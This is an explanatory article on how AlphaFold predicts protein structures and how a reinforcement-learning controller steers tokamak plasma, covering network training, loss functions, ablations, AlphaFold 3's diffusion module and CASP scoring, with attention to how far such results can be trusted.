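# Deep learning in scientific discovery: protein structure prediction, tokamak plasma control, and how far their results can be trusted

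## What does it mean for a neural network to produce a scientific result?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, so no programmer writes out the rules. Since about 2020, scientists have used deep learning on problems that earlier software handled badly. Two of the best-known cases come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its chemical parts. The other system, which DeepMind built with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, controls the magnets that hold a very hot gas in place inside a machine for research on nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the Sun.

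AlphaFold produces a description of a molecule, while the fusion controller produces a stream of commands. Any judgment of how far to trust such systems has to start from this difference, and understanding how much it matters takes some biology and physics.

### Proteins and their structures

Proteins carry out nearly every function of a living cell. Each is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that cells use in twenty standard kinds, and the order of these amino acids is the protein's sequence. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The average length of proteins in Swiss-Prot, the curated section of the international protein catalogue UniProt, is 363 amino acids (UniProt, 2026). The longest, a mouse version of the muscle protein titin, has 35,213.

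The chain folds into a particular shape, in some cases within milliseconds, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Haemoglobin can carry oxygen because its folded chains hold an iron-containing group in a pocket where oxygen can attach and detach. Many drugs work by sitting in a pocket of a protein and blocking it, so drug developers want to know exactly where the protein's atoms are.

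The chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in his 1972 Nobel speech that, in theory, a protein's amino acid sequence alone should determine its shape, as DeepMind recounts in *AlphaFold* (2020). Three years earlier, Cyrus Levinthal had estimated that a typical protein has 10^300 possible conformations, so searching through all of them would take longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins nevertheless fold quickly. For about fifty years, scientists could not compute the shapes of most proteins from their sequences, and a biologist who needed a structure had to determine it in the laboratory.

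Most structures so far come from X-ray crystallography. The experimenter purifies the protein, grows a crystal in which a vast number of copies line up in the same orientation, and sends an intense X-ray beam through it. The crystal scatters the beam into a pattern of spots. The brightness of a spot gives the strength of the scattered wave but not its phase, the point in its cycle at which it arrives, so crystallographers have to recover the phases by other means. They use the strengths and phases to calculate a map of where the electrons are, then fit the atoms into it. Floppy parts of the chain often don't show up in the map because they sit differently in each copy, which smears out their electrons. Cryo-electron microscopy needs no crystal. It images many thousands of separate copies of the molecule in a thin layer of ice, and software combines the views into a three-dimensional map,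 much as a hospital CT scanner does. Researchers then fit the atoms into this map too. One map of the enzyme beta-galactosidase took more than 90,000 images. Electron microscopy has lately overtaken crystallography in new work. It supplied 54.5% of the structures that laboratories deposited in the first quarter of 2026, against 44.5% for X-rays, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026). RCSB PDB is the American partner in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures.

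An experimental structure is a set of atomic positions that scientists infer from measurements, and this takes judgement. In most cases the measurements are not enough to build an atomic model from scratch, according to RCSB PDB's *Methods for Determining Structure*. Scientists therefore add the known sequence and the usual lengths and angles of chemical bonds, and look for a model that agrees with these as well as with the data.

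This leaves room for mistakes. Terwilliger and Bricogne (2014), in *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB*, rate the archive's structures as very good in general but say that most crystallographic models contain some features that a thorough inspection would reject. For example, a modeller may have put a side chain (the part of an amino acid that sticks out from the chain) in a physically implausible position although the map clearly shows another. A subtler problem, which crystallographers call model bias, can occur when the phases come from an assumed model, because the resulting map can show features of that model that the crystal does not contain. In most cases, only the group that solved a structure has ever interpreted its data. Since February 2008, however, the PDB has required depositors of crystal structures to submit their diffraction data,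 so anyone can reinterpret them.

A case from 2020 shows how much the interpretation of experimental data can matter. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) places a protein in a strong magnetic field, probes it with radio waves and infers which atoms lie close together. That year, researchers had NMR data for three of the target proteins in CASP, a blind test of structure prediction held every two years. For two of them, according to *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures*, AlphaFold's predicted structure fitted the data as well as the laboratory's own structure or better. For the third, a protein that moves about a great deal, the laboratory's structure fitted better. Researchers also used one prediction to guide a fresh analysis of the NMR data, and the revised experimental structure scored better on other measures of quality. The experimental structures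 used to judge predictions therefore contain some error themselves. Measurement still has an advantage over prediction, because even a flawed experimental structure has to fit data from the real molecule, whereas a model computes its structure from the sequence without any measurement of that protein.

The bigger problem with experimental structures is that there are so few of them. One can take months or years of work, whereas sequences are cheap, because a machine that reads an organism's DNA yields the sequences of its proteins as well. In 2020 DeepMind set about 170,000 structures in the PDB against 180 million known sequences. By April 1, 2026 the PDB had grown to 251,806 entries, as RCSB PDB (2026) counted them, while UniParc, the most inclusive of UniProt's collections, had reached 1.05 billion sequences in the January release by UniProt (2026). That is roughly 4,000 sequences to each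 structure. (UniProt's main database lists only 203 million, but this reflects a change of policy that UniProt (2025) announced: apart from curated entries and some others of special interest, it now keeps only proteins from a chosen set of reference genomes.)

The gap is wider than 4,000 to one, because many PDB entries show the same protein under different conditions or with another molecule attached. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of distinct proteins with a known structure at around 100,000. Laboratories deposited more than 20,000 structures in 2025, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Reaches a New Milestone* (2026). At that rate they would need about 10,000 years to cover UniProt's main database, even if they never solved the same protein twice. Nobody needs all of these structures, since closely related proteins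 tend to have similar shapes, but for most proteins the realistic choice has long been between a computed structure and none.

### Plasma and the tokamak

The second case comes from physics. When a gas gets hot enough, electrons separate from the atomic nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma, a mixture of freely moving charged particles. Fusion needs a plasma because nuclei repel one another and join only when they collide at great speed, which on Earth requires extreme heat. ITER, the international fusion experiment in southern France, aims for 150 million °C, ten times the temperature of the Sun's core (ITER, *The Tokamak*).

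No solid container can hold the plasma, because any matter vaporises instantly at millions of degrees, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *ITER*. A plasma that touches the wall also loses its heat. Magnets can confine it instead, because charged particles in a magnetic field spiral along the field lines and do not easily cross them. The particles would stream out of the ends of a straight tube, but they can keep circulating in a ring. A machine that confines plasma this way is a tokamak, a word that ITER's *The Machine* traces to a Russian acronym for "toroidal chamber with magnetic coils".

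However strong the magnets are, they need continual adjustment because the plasma moves. It carries an electric current, so it produces its own magnetic field and responds to every change in the surrounding coils. Physicists also prefer to stretch the plasma vertically because a tall plasma keeps its heat better, but a tall plasma tends to drift up or down. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, worked on a tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high and 19 control coils. In one of their experiments the vertical instability had a growth rate of 1.4 kHz, so a small uncorrected displacement would grow to nearly three times its size in about 0.7 milliseconds. The control system has to measure the plasma and adjust the coils many times within each millisecond. Engineers ordinarily design a set of separate controllers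 to do this, which Degrave and colleagues replaced with a single neural network.

### What a network is and how it trains

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and applies a simple function f that bends the result:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

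Without the bend, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships. The weights and constants, which training treats the same way, determine what the network computes. They typically start as random numbers, so an untrained network returns nonsense.

Training changes the weights step by step. A formula, the loss, turns the error in an output into a single number, and calculus shows whether raising each weight would raise or lower that number. The smallest possible case has one weight, w = 2, with no constant and no bend. For the input 3 the right answer is 9, but the calculation gives 2 × 3 = 6. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 9, and its slope with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. The slope is negative, so raising w slightly lowers the loss. The training program moves w in the opposite direction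 to the slope, by a small fraction of its size. If that fraction is one hundredth, w goes from 2 to 2.18, and the same input now gives 6.54. Training a large network adjusts millions of weights at once in this way, over a huge number of examples. Afterwards the weights usually stay fixed, and using the network means running the calculation on a new input. People can inspect every weight and still not understand why the network produced a given output, which philosophers call opacity.

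The core of AlphaFold's training is supervised learning, in which the error signal comes from examples with known answers. The network receives the sequence of a protein whose structure a laboratory has already determined, along with the sequences of its evolutionary relatives, and computes a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen. The loss measures how far these positions are from the experimental ones, and training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. DeepMind drew on the roughly 170,000 structures then in the PDB. Jumper and colleagues report that supervised training on PDB data was enough for high accuracy, although adding further data improved it.

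The plasma controller could not train in this way, because nobody has a list of the correct voltages for 19 coils at every instant. Degrave and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which needs only a score. They wrote a reward function that scores each momentary state of the plasma higher when its current, position and shape are closer to what the operator wants. A training algorithm then tried voltages in a simulated tokamak and adjusted the network's weights towards choices that earned more reward over time. The resulting network, called a control policy, takes in the machine's measurements and returns a voltage for each coil 10,000 times a second. The researchers ran it on the real tokamak with no further training.

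In both cases, the training signal is a proxy for the result scientists want. AlphaFold's loss compares its predictions with structures that laboratories have already solved, while biologists mostly want to know about proteins that nobody has measured. The tokamak controller's reward was computed in a simulator. Degrave and colleagues knew that the simulator represents the plasma poorly under some conditions, so they designed the training to avoid them. A low loss or a high reward is therefore only a reason for optimism, and the result still has to be tested on proteins outside the training set or on a real plasma.

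### Claims and performances

AlphaFold's output is essentially a file of coordinates in which each line gives the position of one atom. Together, the coordinates are a claim about a real molecule, and the claim is true if they are close enough to the atoms' actual positions. Structural biologists measure the errors in ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across). A predicted structure can be right in one region and badly wrong in another, and a wrong structure still looks like a protein. AlphaFold estimates its accuracy for every residue, but those estimates are also predictions. An error may be discovered only years later, when a laboratory determines the structure experimentally, or it may never be discovered.

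The controller outputs voltages, which can't be true or false, so it is judged by whether the plasma stays where the operator wants it. Degrave and colleagues aimed to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target, about 3% of the highest value they requested in their basic test, and the plasma's outline within 2 centimetres. If the controller loses control of a plasma with a fast-growing instability, the instruments show it within milliseconds, so no second experiment is needed to detect the failure.

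The contrast is not perfectly clean. Physicists check the outline by reconstructing the plasma's edge from indirect measurements, so interpretation enters here too, and the reconstruction matched camera images to about a centimetre. More important, only the single run is a pure performance. Someone who says that the controller will hold this shape tomorrow, or that the method would work on a larger tokamak, makes a claim that could be false. The same is true of the statement that AlphaFold is accurate, which is about a method and thousands of proteins, not any one structure. People use the word "result" for both the individual output and the general statement, but a method with an excellent record can still produce a wrong structure, and one wrong structure does not discredit the method.

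Predicted protein structures and plasma controllers need different evidence before their results count as established. DeepMind has offered predicted structures for nearly every catalogued protein since July 2022. If a predicted structure counts as established only after a laboratory has determined the same one, almost none of them will ever qualify. If it counts sooner, it needs support other than a measurement of that protein, most obviously the method's record on other proteins. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) take the stricter view in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* that a prediction can speed up the experiment but cannot replace it. The controller avoids this problem because every run tests it, though only on the plasma in that run.

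## How does AlphaFold turn a sequence into a structure?

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in CASP in 2020, uses a single network to predict a protein's atom positions from its sequence and those of its evolutionary relatives. Training can therefore trace an error in the final positions back through every earlier step and correct the weights there. The first AlphaFold, from 2018, worked in two stages. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2 and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024, describes them in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026). An off-the-shelf network from computer vision predicted the distances between residues, and a separate procedure then bent the chain like a jointed robot arm until it matched those distances.

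### Clues from related proteins

To start a prediction, programs search large databases for sequences similar enough to the protein's own to suggest a common ancestor. Some of these databases include DNA that researchers collected in soil and seawater, and one that Jumper and colleagues assembled covers 2.2 billion sequences. The programs line up the matches in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. A typical MSA has a few hundred to a few thousand rows, according to Hayduk's guide *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (2026). AlphaFold can also use up to four known structures of related proteins as templates, but it works without them.

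Related proteins usually keep the same fold even as their sequences diverge. Suppose two residues touch in the folded protein, one positively charged and the other negatively charged, so they attract each other. If a mutation makes the positive residue negative, the two repel each other. A second mutation that makes the other residue positive restores the attraction, and natural selection favours organisms that have it. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which biologists call covariation.

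Here is an invented alignment of eight related proteins at six positions. Each letter stands for an amino acid. K (lysine) carries a positive charge and E (glutamate) a negative one.

| | 11 | 12 | 13 | … | 70 | 71 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein 1 | G | K | L | … | P | E | S |
| Protein 2 | G | K | L | … | P | E | T |
| Protein 3 | G | K | V | … | P | E | S |
| Protein 4 | G | K | V | … | P | E | T |
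| Protein 5 | G | E | L | … | P | K | S |
| Protein 6 | G | E | L | … | P | K | T |
| Protein 7 | G | E | V | … | P | K | S |
| Protein 8 | G | E | V | … | P | K | T |

Positions 11 and 70 never change, which suggests that they matter but gives no hint of what they touch. Positions 12 and 71 swap charges together in every row. Mutual information, a standard measure of how much one column tells us about another, puts a number on this:

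I(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of rows with amino acid a in column i and b in column j, p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each column alone, and the sum runs over all combinations that occur. For positions 12 and 71, K occurs with E in half the rows and E with K in the other half. If the columns were independent, each combination would occur in a quarter of the rows. The sum is ½ · log₂ 2 + ½ · log₂ 2 = 1 bit. For positions 12 and 13, each of the four combinations occurs in a quarter of the rows, as expected for independent columns, and the sum is 0. So positions 12 and 71 are probably in contact, even though 58 residues separate them along the chain.

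Real alignments are harder to interpret. Proteins 5 to 8 might all descend from one ancestor in which both changes happened once, by accident, so the four rows would count as a single coincidence. Covariation can also be indirect. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may change together without touching. Jumper and colleagues gave the network the alignment itself and let it learn how to use it through training, rather than supplying a formula for sorting out these cases.

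Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond about 100 brings only small gains. They also reran AlphaFold on the 2020 CASP proteins without some of the databases and scored the results by GDT, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as more of the chain lies close to its experimental position. Leaving out either of two databases rich in environmental DNA lowered the average score by 0.4 or 0.7 points, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. The researchers suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but can refine that shape largely without it.

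### Two tables that update each other

The network stores its working results in two tables. The MSA table has a cell for each residue of each aligned sequence. The pair table has a cell for each pair of residues in the target protein, so a protein of 300 residues has 90,000 cells. Each cell in either table holds a list of numbers whose meaning nobody fixes in advance. According to Hayduk, each cell of the pair table initially records only the two amino acids and how far apart they are along the chain, with all separations above 32 positions recorded as the same. The pair table therefore contains no information about covariation at the start.

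Both tables then pass through the Evoformer, a series of 48 blocks of calculation with the same design but different learned parameters. Much of the calculation uses attention, an operation also used in today's chatbots. To update a cell, attention scores it against each cell in a chosen set, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of those cells' contents to the original cell. Training determines which combinations of cell contents score highly.

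A block first updates the MSA table. Attention along each row combines information from different positions in the same protein. The pair table raises the attention scores between residues it already links, so they exchange more information. Attention down each column then combines information from the same position across all the relatives. Then a small ordinary neural network, called the transition, processes each cell separately.

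Next, the MSA table updates the pair table. For residues i and j, the block takes the two corresponding cells in each row, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and combines the products over all the rows. The alignment above shows why this picks up covariation. Suppose one number in each cell stood for charge, +1 for K and −1 for E. For positions 12 and 71, the product is −1 in all eight rows, so the average is −1. For positions 12 and 13, with L as +1 and V as −1, the products cancel and the average is 0. The actual numbers are learned in training and need not stand for anything so simple. Earlier systems passed information this way once, whereas AlphaFold does it in every block, so the updated pair table can change the next round of attention in the MSA table.

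The last part of the block deals with geometry. The pair table describes each pair of residues separately, so nothing stops it from holding descriptions that no object could satisfy. If residue 10 is 6 Å from residue 40, and residue 40 is 7 Å from residue 90, then residues 10 and 90 can be at most 13 Å apart. This is the triangle inequality, and it has to hold for every three residues. AlphaFold therefore updates each pair by going through all the triangles that contain it:

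new z(i, j) = z(i, j) + f( Σₖ a(i, k) · b(j, k) )

z(i, j) is the content of the cell for residues i and j. The numbers a(i, k) and b(j, k) come from the cells for the other two sides of the triangle, with k as the third corner, and f is another learned step. The sum runs over every possible k, which for 300 residues means 27 million combinations in the whole table. A second version of this "triangle multiplicative update" uses the cells in the opposite direction, and a triangle form of attention follows. Jumper and colleagues originally developed the multiplicative update as a cheaper replacement for the attention. Either one alone gave high accuracy, but the two together did better.

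This makes it easy for the network to compare the relevant distances, but does not force them to be consistent, because the cells contain learned numbers and the formula would also run on inconsistent ones. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold paper before publication, argues in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that the approach offers a general lesson. Many groups, including AlQuraishi's own, had tried to impose the triangle inequality mathematically, while DeepMind built it into the way information moves through the network. The distances are guaranteed to be consistent only once the network places the residues in space, because distances between real positions always satisfy the inequality.

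### From tables to atoms

That happens in the structure module, which receives the pair table and the first row of the MSA table, the one for the target protein itself. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid triangle of three atoms. To say where this triangle is takes a rotation R and a shift t, which together make up the residue's frame, T = (R, t). The frame converts a position x, as measured from the residue, into a position in the common space:

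T ∘ x = R x + t

AlphaFold starts with all the residues at the origin, facing the same way. Jumper calls this a "black hole" and the least physical structure in the world. Each residue then moves freely, as if the bonds between neighbours did not exist. If the chain stayed connected, turning one joint would swing everything beyond it, so a correction in the middle of a 300-residue chain, which has about 900 joints, would move the far end out of place. Free-floating residues can all move to better positions at once, in a handful of steps.

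At each step, the residues exchange information through what Jumper and colleagues call invariant point attention. Each residue generates a few points at learned positions relative to itself, and its frame places them in the common space. The attention score for residues i and j has three parts: an ordinary learned score, a contribution from the pair table, and a penalty that grows with the distance between their points,

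− w · Σₚ ‖ Tᵢ ∘ qᵢₚ − Tⱼ ∘ kⱼₚ ‖²

where qᵢₚ and kⱼₚ are the points of the two residues, p numbers the points, ‖ ‖ is the length of the line between them, and w is a learned weight. Because the term can only lower the score, it favours residues that are close in space. "Invariant" means that the score stays the same if the whole protein turns or moves, since both points then move together and the distance between them does not change. The result of the exchange determines a small rotation and shift for each residue. According to Hayduk, the module repeats this step eight times with the same weights. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, which fix the positions of the remaining atoms.

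The network then feeds its output back in as input and runs again, up to three more times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. To see how the structure develops, they kept the trained network fixed and trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 Evoformer blocks, which gave them 192 intermediate structures across the four passes. After the first few blocks, the structure improves smoothly. For a bacterial protein called LmrP, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the parts many times and needed nearly its full depth.

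The free-floating residues do not always end up properly joined. A final program, which is not a neural network, therefore adjusts the atoms' positions using a conventional physical model of the forces between them. This step, called relaxation, repairs broken bonds and overlapping atoms, but Jumper and colleagues found that it does not make the structure more accurate.

### What the training rewards

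Subtracting the predicted coordinates from the experimental ones would make a poor loss, because a perfect prediction in a different orientation would score terribly. Overlaying the two structures as closely as possible fixes this, but fails when a protein consists of two rigid halves and the prediction gets the hinge between them slightly wrong. Any single overlay then makes a large part of the chain look bad, even though both halves are right.

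AlphaFold's main loss, the frame-aligned point error (FAPE), measures the error from the position of every residue in turn:

dᵢⱼ = ‖ Tᵢ⁻¹ ∘ xⱼ − (Tᵢ*)⁻¹ ∘ xⱼ* ‖

FAPE = (1 / 10 Å) · average over all i and j of min(dᵢⱼ, 10 Å)

- xⱼ is the predicted position of atom j, and xⱼ* is its position in the experimental structure.
- Tᵢ is the predicted frame of residue i, and Tᵢ* is the same residue's frame in the experimental structure.
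- Tᵢ⁻¹ reverses the frame, so Tᵢ⁻¹ ∘ xⱼ = Rᵢ⁻¹(xⱼ − tᵢ) is the position of atom j as seen from residue i.
- dᵢⱼ is the distance between where residue i "should" see atom j and where the prediction puts it.
- min(dᵢⱼ, 10 Å) caps each error at 10 Å, and dividing by 10 Å turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

If four such errors are 1, 2, 3 and 25 Å, the last one counts as 10, the average is 4, and the loss is 0.4. In the hinge example, atoms seen from their own half have tiny errors, and errors for those seen from the other half count as at most 10 Å each. But because of the cap, shrinking an error from 25 Å to 20 Å leaves the loss unchanged, so the slope is zero and training gets no signal from that error. Hayduk notes that DeepMind therefore removed the cap for the backbone in about a tenth of the training batches.

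FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image. A loss based on distances alone cannot do this, because all the distances inside the two are identical. The mirror image is wrong because living cells build proteins almost entirely from amino acids of one handedness. *Flow Autoencoders are Effective Protein Tokenizers* (2025) criticizes FAPE because its computation grows with the number of frames times the number of atoms, and because errors in bond angles can make training uneven. The second problem is part of the reason AlphaFold 2 needs additional penalties for bad bonds and angles.

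Jumper and colleagues also trained the network on other tasks. For example, it has to predict the distance between each pair of residues directly from the pair table, and estimate its own error, which gives the confidence score pLDDT. In another task, a program hides or alters random entries in the alignment and the network has to restore them. If the program hides the K at position 71 of protein 6 above, position 13 doesn't help, but the E at position 12 makes K the obvious answer. To do well, the network has to learn covariation, without anyone specifying a formula for it. The task also rewards learning which sequences are closely related. The idea comes from language models that learn by filling in missing words.

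The other addition, self-distillation, uses proteins with no known structure. After a first round of training, the network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, and the researchers kept its most confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from these predictions and one quarter from the PDB. This would be circular if both networks received the same inputs, but the second received only part of each alignment and cropped pieces of the chain, so it had to reproduce the first network's predictions from less information. Jumper and colleagues report that this improved accuracy considerably.

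The final training was modest by present standards. It used experimental structures released up to April 2018 and ran for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips. In *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a talk to start-up founders, Jumper said that most of the computing had gone into ideas that did not work.

### Which parts mattered

Researchers measure how much a part of a network contributes with an ablation, in which they remove the part, train the network again and compare the results. Before the paper came out, many specialists expected the biggest gain to come from equivariance, a popular research subject at the time. A network is equivariant if its output turns along with its input, and invariant point attention supplied this property. In a 2026 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Jumper recalled that removing invariant point attention lowered the score by about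 2 to 2.5 points of GDT, out of a lead of about 30 over the first AlphaFold. Replacing the full alignment with a summary of pairwise correlations lowered it by 1 or 2 points.

Removing a single component rarely did much damage. The largest loss, 12 to 15 points by Jumper's recollection, came from removing invariant point attention and recycling together. Jumper explains that the team had solved most problems in two ways, so either solution could cover for the other. AlQuraishi gives a similar interpretation and adds that the eight light steps of invariant point attention achieve much of what three extra passes through the whole Evoformer do. He also notes that the hidden-entry task matters most for proteins with few relatives, and stops helping when there is only a single sequence. Jumper summed up the ablations as "Which parts mattered? All of it" on a slide in his 2024 Nobel lecture, *Building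 chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*.

Another way to study the question is to switch off parts of a trained network. Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, did this with OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, running on AlphaFold's own weights. They measured the change in TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, for 154 proteins that the intact network predicted well. Without the transitions, the small networks that process each cell separately, the score typically fell by about 0.8, a near-total collapse. Column attention, which compares relatives at the same position, was the most important kind of attention. With that kind alone, the median loss was only 0.089. Switching off triangle attention made little difference for most proteins, while the effect of the triangle multiplicative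 update varied greatly between proteins.

These numbers are not comparable with DeepMind's. A network trained with a part comes to depend on it, and removing the part gives everything downstream input unlike anything in its training. A network trained without the part might do well. Hayes and Krishnan's results therefore show what the finished AlphaFold relies on, while DeepMind's ablations come closer to showing what a structure predictor needs.

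AlphaFold's designers built a good deal of knowledge into the network. It takes related sequences as input, compares pairs of residues in triangles, treats each residue's backbone as rigid, and treats a protein's structure as unchanged by rotation. It learns other things from the data. For example, it builds hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold much of a fold together, well without a score for them. It also starts training without a rule for how far apart neighbouring residues should be, although a penalty for broken bonds is added late in training. Whether this amounts to physical knowledge is disputed.

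Built-in assumptions can also make a network less accurate. At one stage, the pair table's calculations included convolutions, which combine neighbouring cells and work well on photographs. When someone on the team deleted them, the network became more accurate, despite having fewer weights. AlQuraishi's laboratory later trained AlphaFold 2 on 1% of the available structures and found that it matched or beat the first AlphaFold. Jumper argues from this result that the new ideas helped as much as a hundredfold increase in data. Because the comparison covers all the changes at once, it doesn't show that any one of them was indispensable.

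### AlphaFold 3 and after

AlphaFold 2 handles only proteins, because its frames and side-chain angles describe amino acids. In a cell, proteins bind DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules, including most drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a rebuilt system that predicts all of these together. The user supplies the sequences of any proteins, DNA or RNA and a text code for the chemical structure of each small molecule.

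The ablations shaped the design of AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures had convinced Jumper that, beyond the first few layers, the Evoformer was mostly improving geometry and making little use of evolutionary data. AlphaFold 3 therefore processes the alignment in only four blocks and then discards it. A simpler module, the Pairformer, then runs for 48 blocks on the pair table and a single row for the target, keeping the triangle operations. The alignment still matters as much as before, since Abramson and colleagues found that proteins with few known relatives remain harder to predict.

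The bigger change is in how the atoms get their positions. The structure module is gone, along with its frames and its built-in treatment of rotation, and a diffusion module replaces it. Diffusion models, as Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, explains, learn to remove noise from data. During training, a program shifts every atom of a known structure by a random amount,

x_noisy = x_true + σ · ε

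where ε is a random number for each coordinate and σ sets the strength of the noise. The network receives x_noisy, together with the pair table, and has to recover x_true. When σ is small, the overall shape is still visible and the task is to correct local chemistry, such as the lengths of bonds. When σ is large, the atoms are scattered and the network has to work out the general arrangement. To make a prediction, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps. Instead of building in the rule that orientation doesn't matter, the researchers show the network structures in random orientations and let it learn this.

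This approach also removed the need for penalties on bad bonds, which matters for small molecules because their chemistry is so varied. It also means that AlphaFold 3 samples structures, so different starting noise can give a different answer. Abramson and colleagues used 1,000 random seeds for complexes of antibodies and their targets, then picked the highest-ranked structure. A diffusion model may also hallucinate a neat fold in a floppy region, which AlphaFold 2 tends to draw as a long loose ribbon. The team added predictions from an AlphaFold 2 model to the training data so that the new network would learn to draw the ribbons too.

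Since then, developers have mostly adapted this design. Boltz, an open-source family of models, also keeps the triangle operations on the pair table, as Hayes and Krishnan note. Boltz-2 (2025) adds an estimate of how strongly a small molecule binds to its protein, which drug developers badly want to know. Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company that uses AlphaFold's ideas to design drugs, announced a more powerful system of its own in February 2026. It published test results but very little about the architecture.

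Other researchers are removing parts of AlphaFold's design. Pairmixer, from 2025, drops the attention operations from the main trunk and keeps the triangle multiplicative update. Its developers report similar accuracy at up to four times the speed on long sequences, which fits with Hayes and Krishnan's finding that triangle attention is unnecessary for most proteins. Apple's SimpleFold, from the same year, has no alignment, pair table or triangle operations, only a large general-purpose network that moves atoms from noise to a structure. It comes close to the best systems on standard tests, but it trained on roughly nine million predicted structures as well as the PDB, so its training data may have given it much of what DeepMind's team built into AlphaFold by hand.

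## How was AlphaFold shown to work?

The strongest evidence that AlphaFold works on proteins outside its training data comes from CASP, in which teams submit predicted structures before anyone publishes the experimental ones.

### The design of CASP

In the early 1990s, researchers reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did much worse on real problems. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of the successes may have been "postdictions" of structures the predictors already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up CASP in 1994 to rule this out. In the first round, predictions were essentially random for proteins with no detectable relative of known structure.

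Experimental laboratories supply the test proteins, called targets. A group that has solved a structure, or expects to soon, sends the sequence to the organisers. It keeps the structure out of papers, preprints, conference talks and the PDB until the predictors have finished, so nobody can train on it or look it up. The organisers publish the sequence, and predictors typically have three weeks to submit up to five models. In 2024, 56 experimental groups from 15 countries provided 101 targets.

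Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. They know each group only by a number and cannot compete in the category they judge. Some targets are much easier than others because the PDB may already contain the structures of related proteins, so assessors report separately on "free modelling" targets, which have no detectable relative of known structure.

### Two ways to measure error

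The oldest measure is the root-mean-square deviation (r.m.s.d.). Software overlays the predicted and experimental structures as closely as possible and measures the distance dᵢ between the two positions of each residue's alpha carbon, an atom in the backbone. For N residues,

r.m.s.d. = √[ (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N ]

The root-mean-square deviation (r.m.s.d.) squares each error, so large errors count heavily. Suppose 95 of a protein's 100 residues are 0.8 Å from their experimental positions, and a loose end of 5 residues is 20 Å off. The r.m.s.d. is √[(95 × 0.8² + 5 × 20²) / 100], or about 4.5 Å, although nearly all of the prediction is excellent. DeepMind therefore reported r.m.s.d.₉₅, which leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of residues and would be 0.8 Å here. This makes the measure less sensitive to faults in the experimental structure, but it sometimes leaves out real errors in the prediction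 too.

CASP's main measure, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), counts residues that are close to the right place:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of residues whose alpha carbons are within 1 Å of their experimental positions, and the other three terms use limits of 2, 4 and 8 Å. If 60% of residues are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75. An error of 9 Å lowers the score as much as one of 50 Å, so a badly placed tail cannot ruin the score of an otherwise good model.

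On the rough scale of Lupas and colleagues, a model scoring 20 is largely random, one scoring 50 has the right overall fold, and one scoring 70 is accurate both overall and locally. A model scoring above 95 is as accurate as one built from experimental data. According to DeepMind, Moult informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment.

### The 2020 result

CASP14, the 2020 round, had 146 entries. Jumper and colleagues compared them on 87 domains, the compact units into which many protein chains fold. AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å (r.m.s.d.₉₅), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Including side chains, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å.

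Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report the assessors' scores in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*. The assessors ranked groups by z-score, which is how far a group's entry on a target was from the average entry, divided by the spread among entries. AlphaFold's z-scores added up to 244.0, and the second group's to 90.8. These totals compare AlphaFold with its rivals. Its closeness to experiment is measured by GDT_TS, for which its median was 92.4. This is above Moult's threshold and a little below the figure of 95 given by Lupas and colleagues, who still place it in the range of experimental structures. The median on the free-modelling targets was 87.0. Of 92 domains, 87 scored above 70 and 58 above 90.

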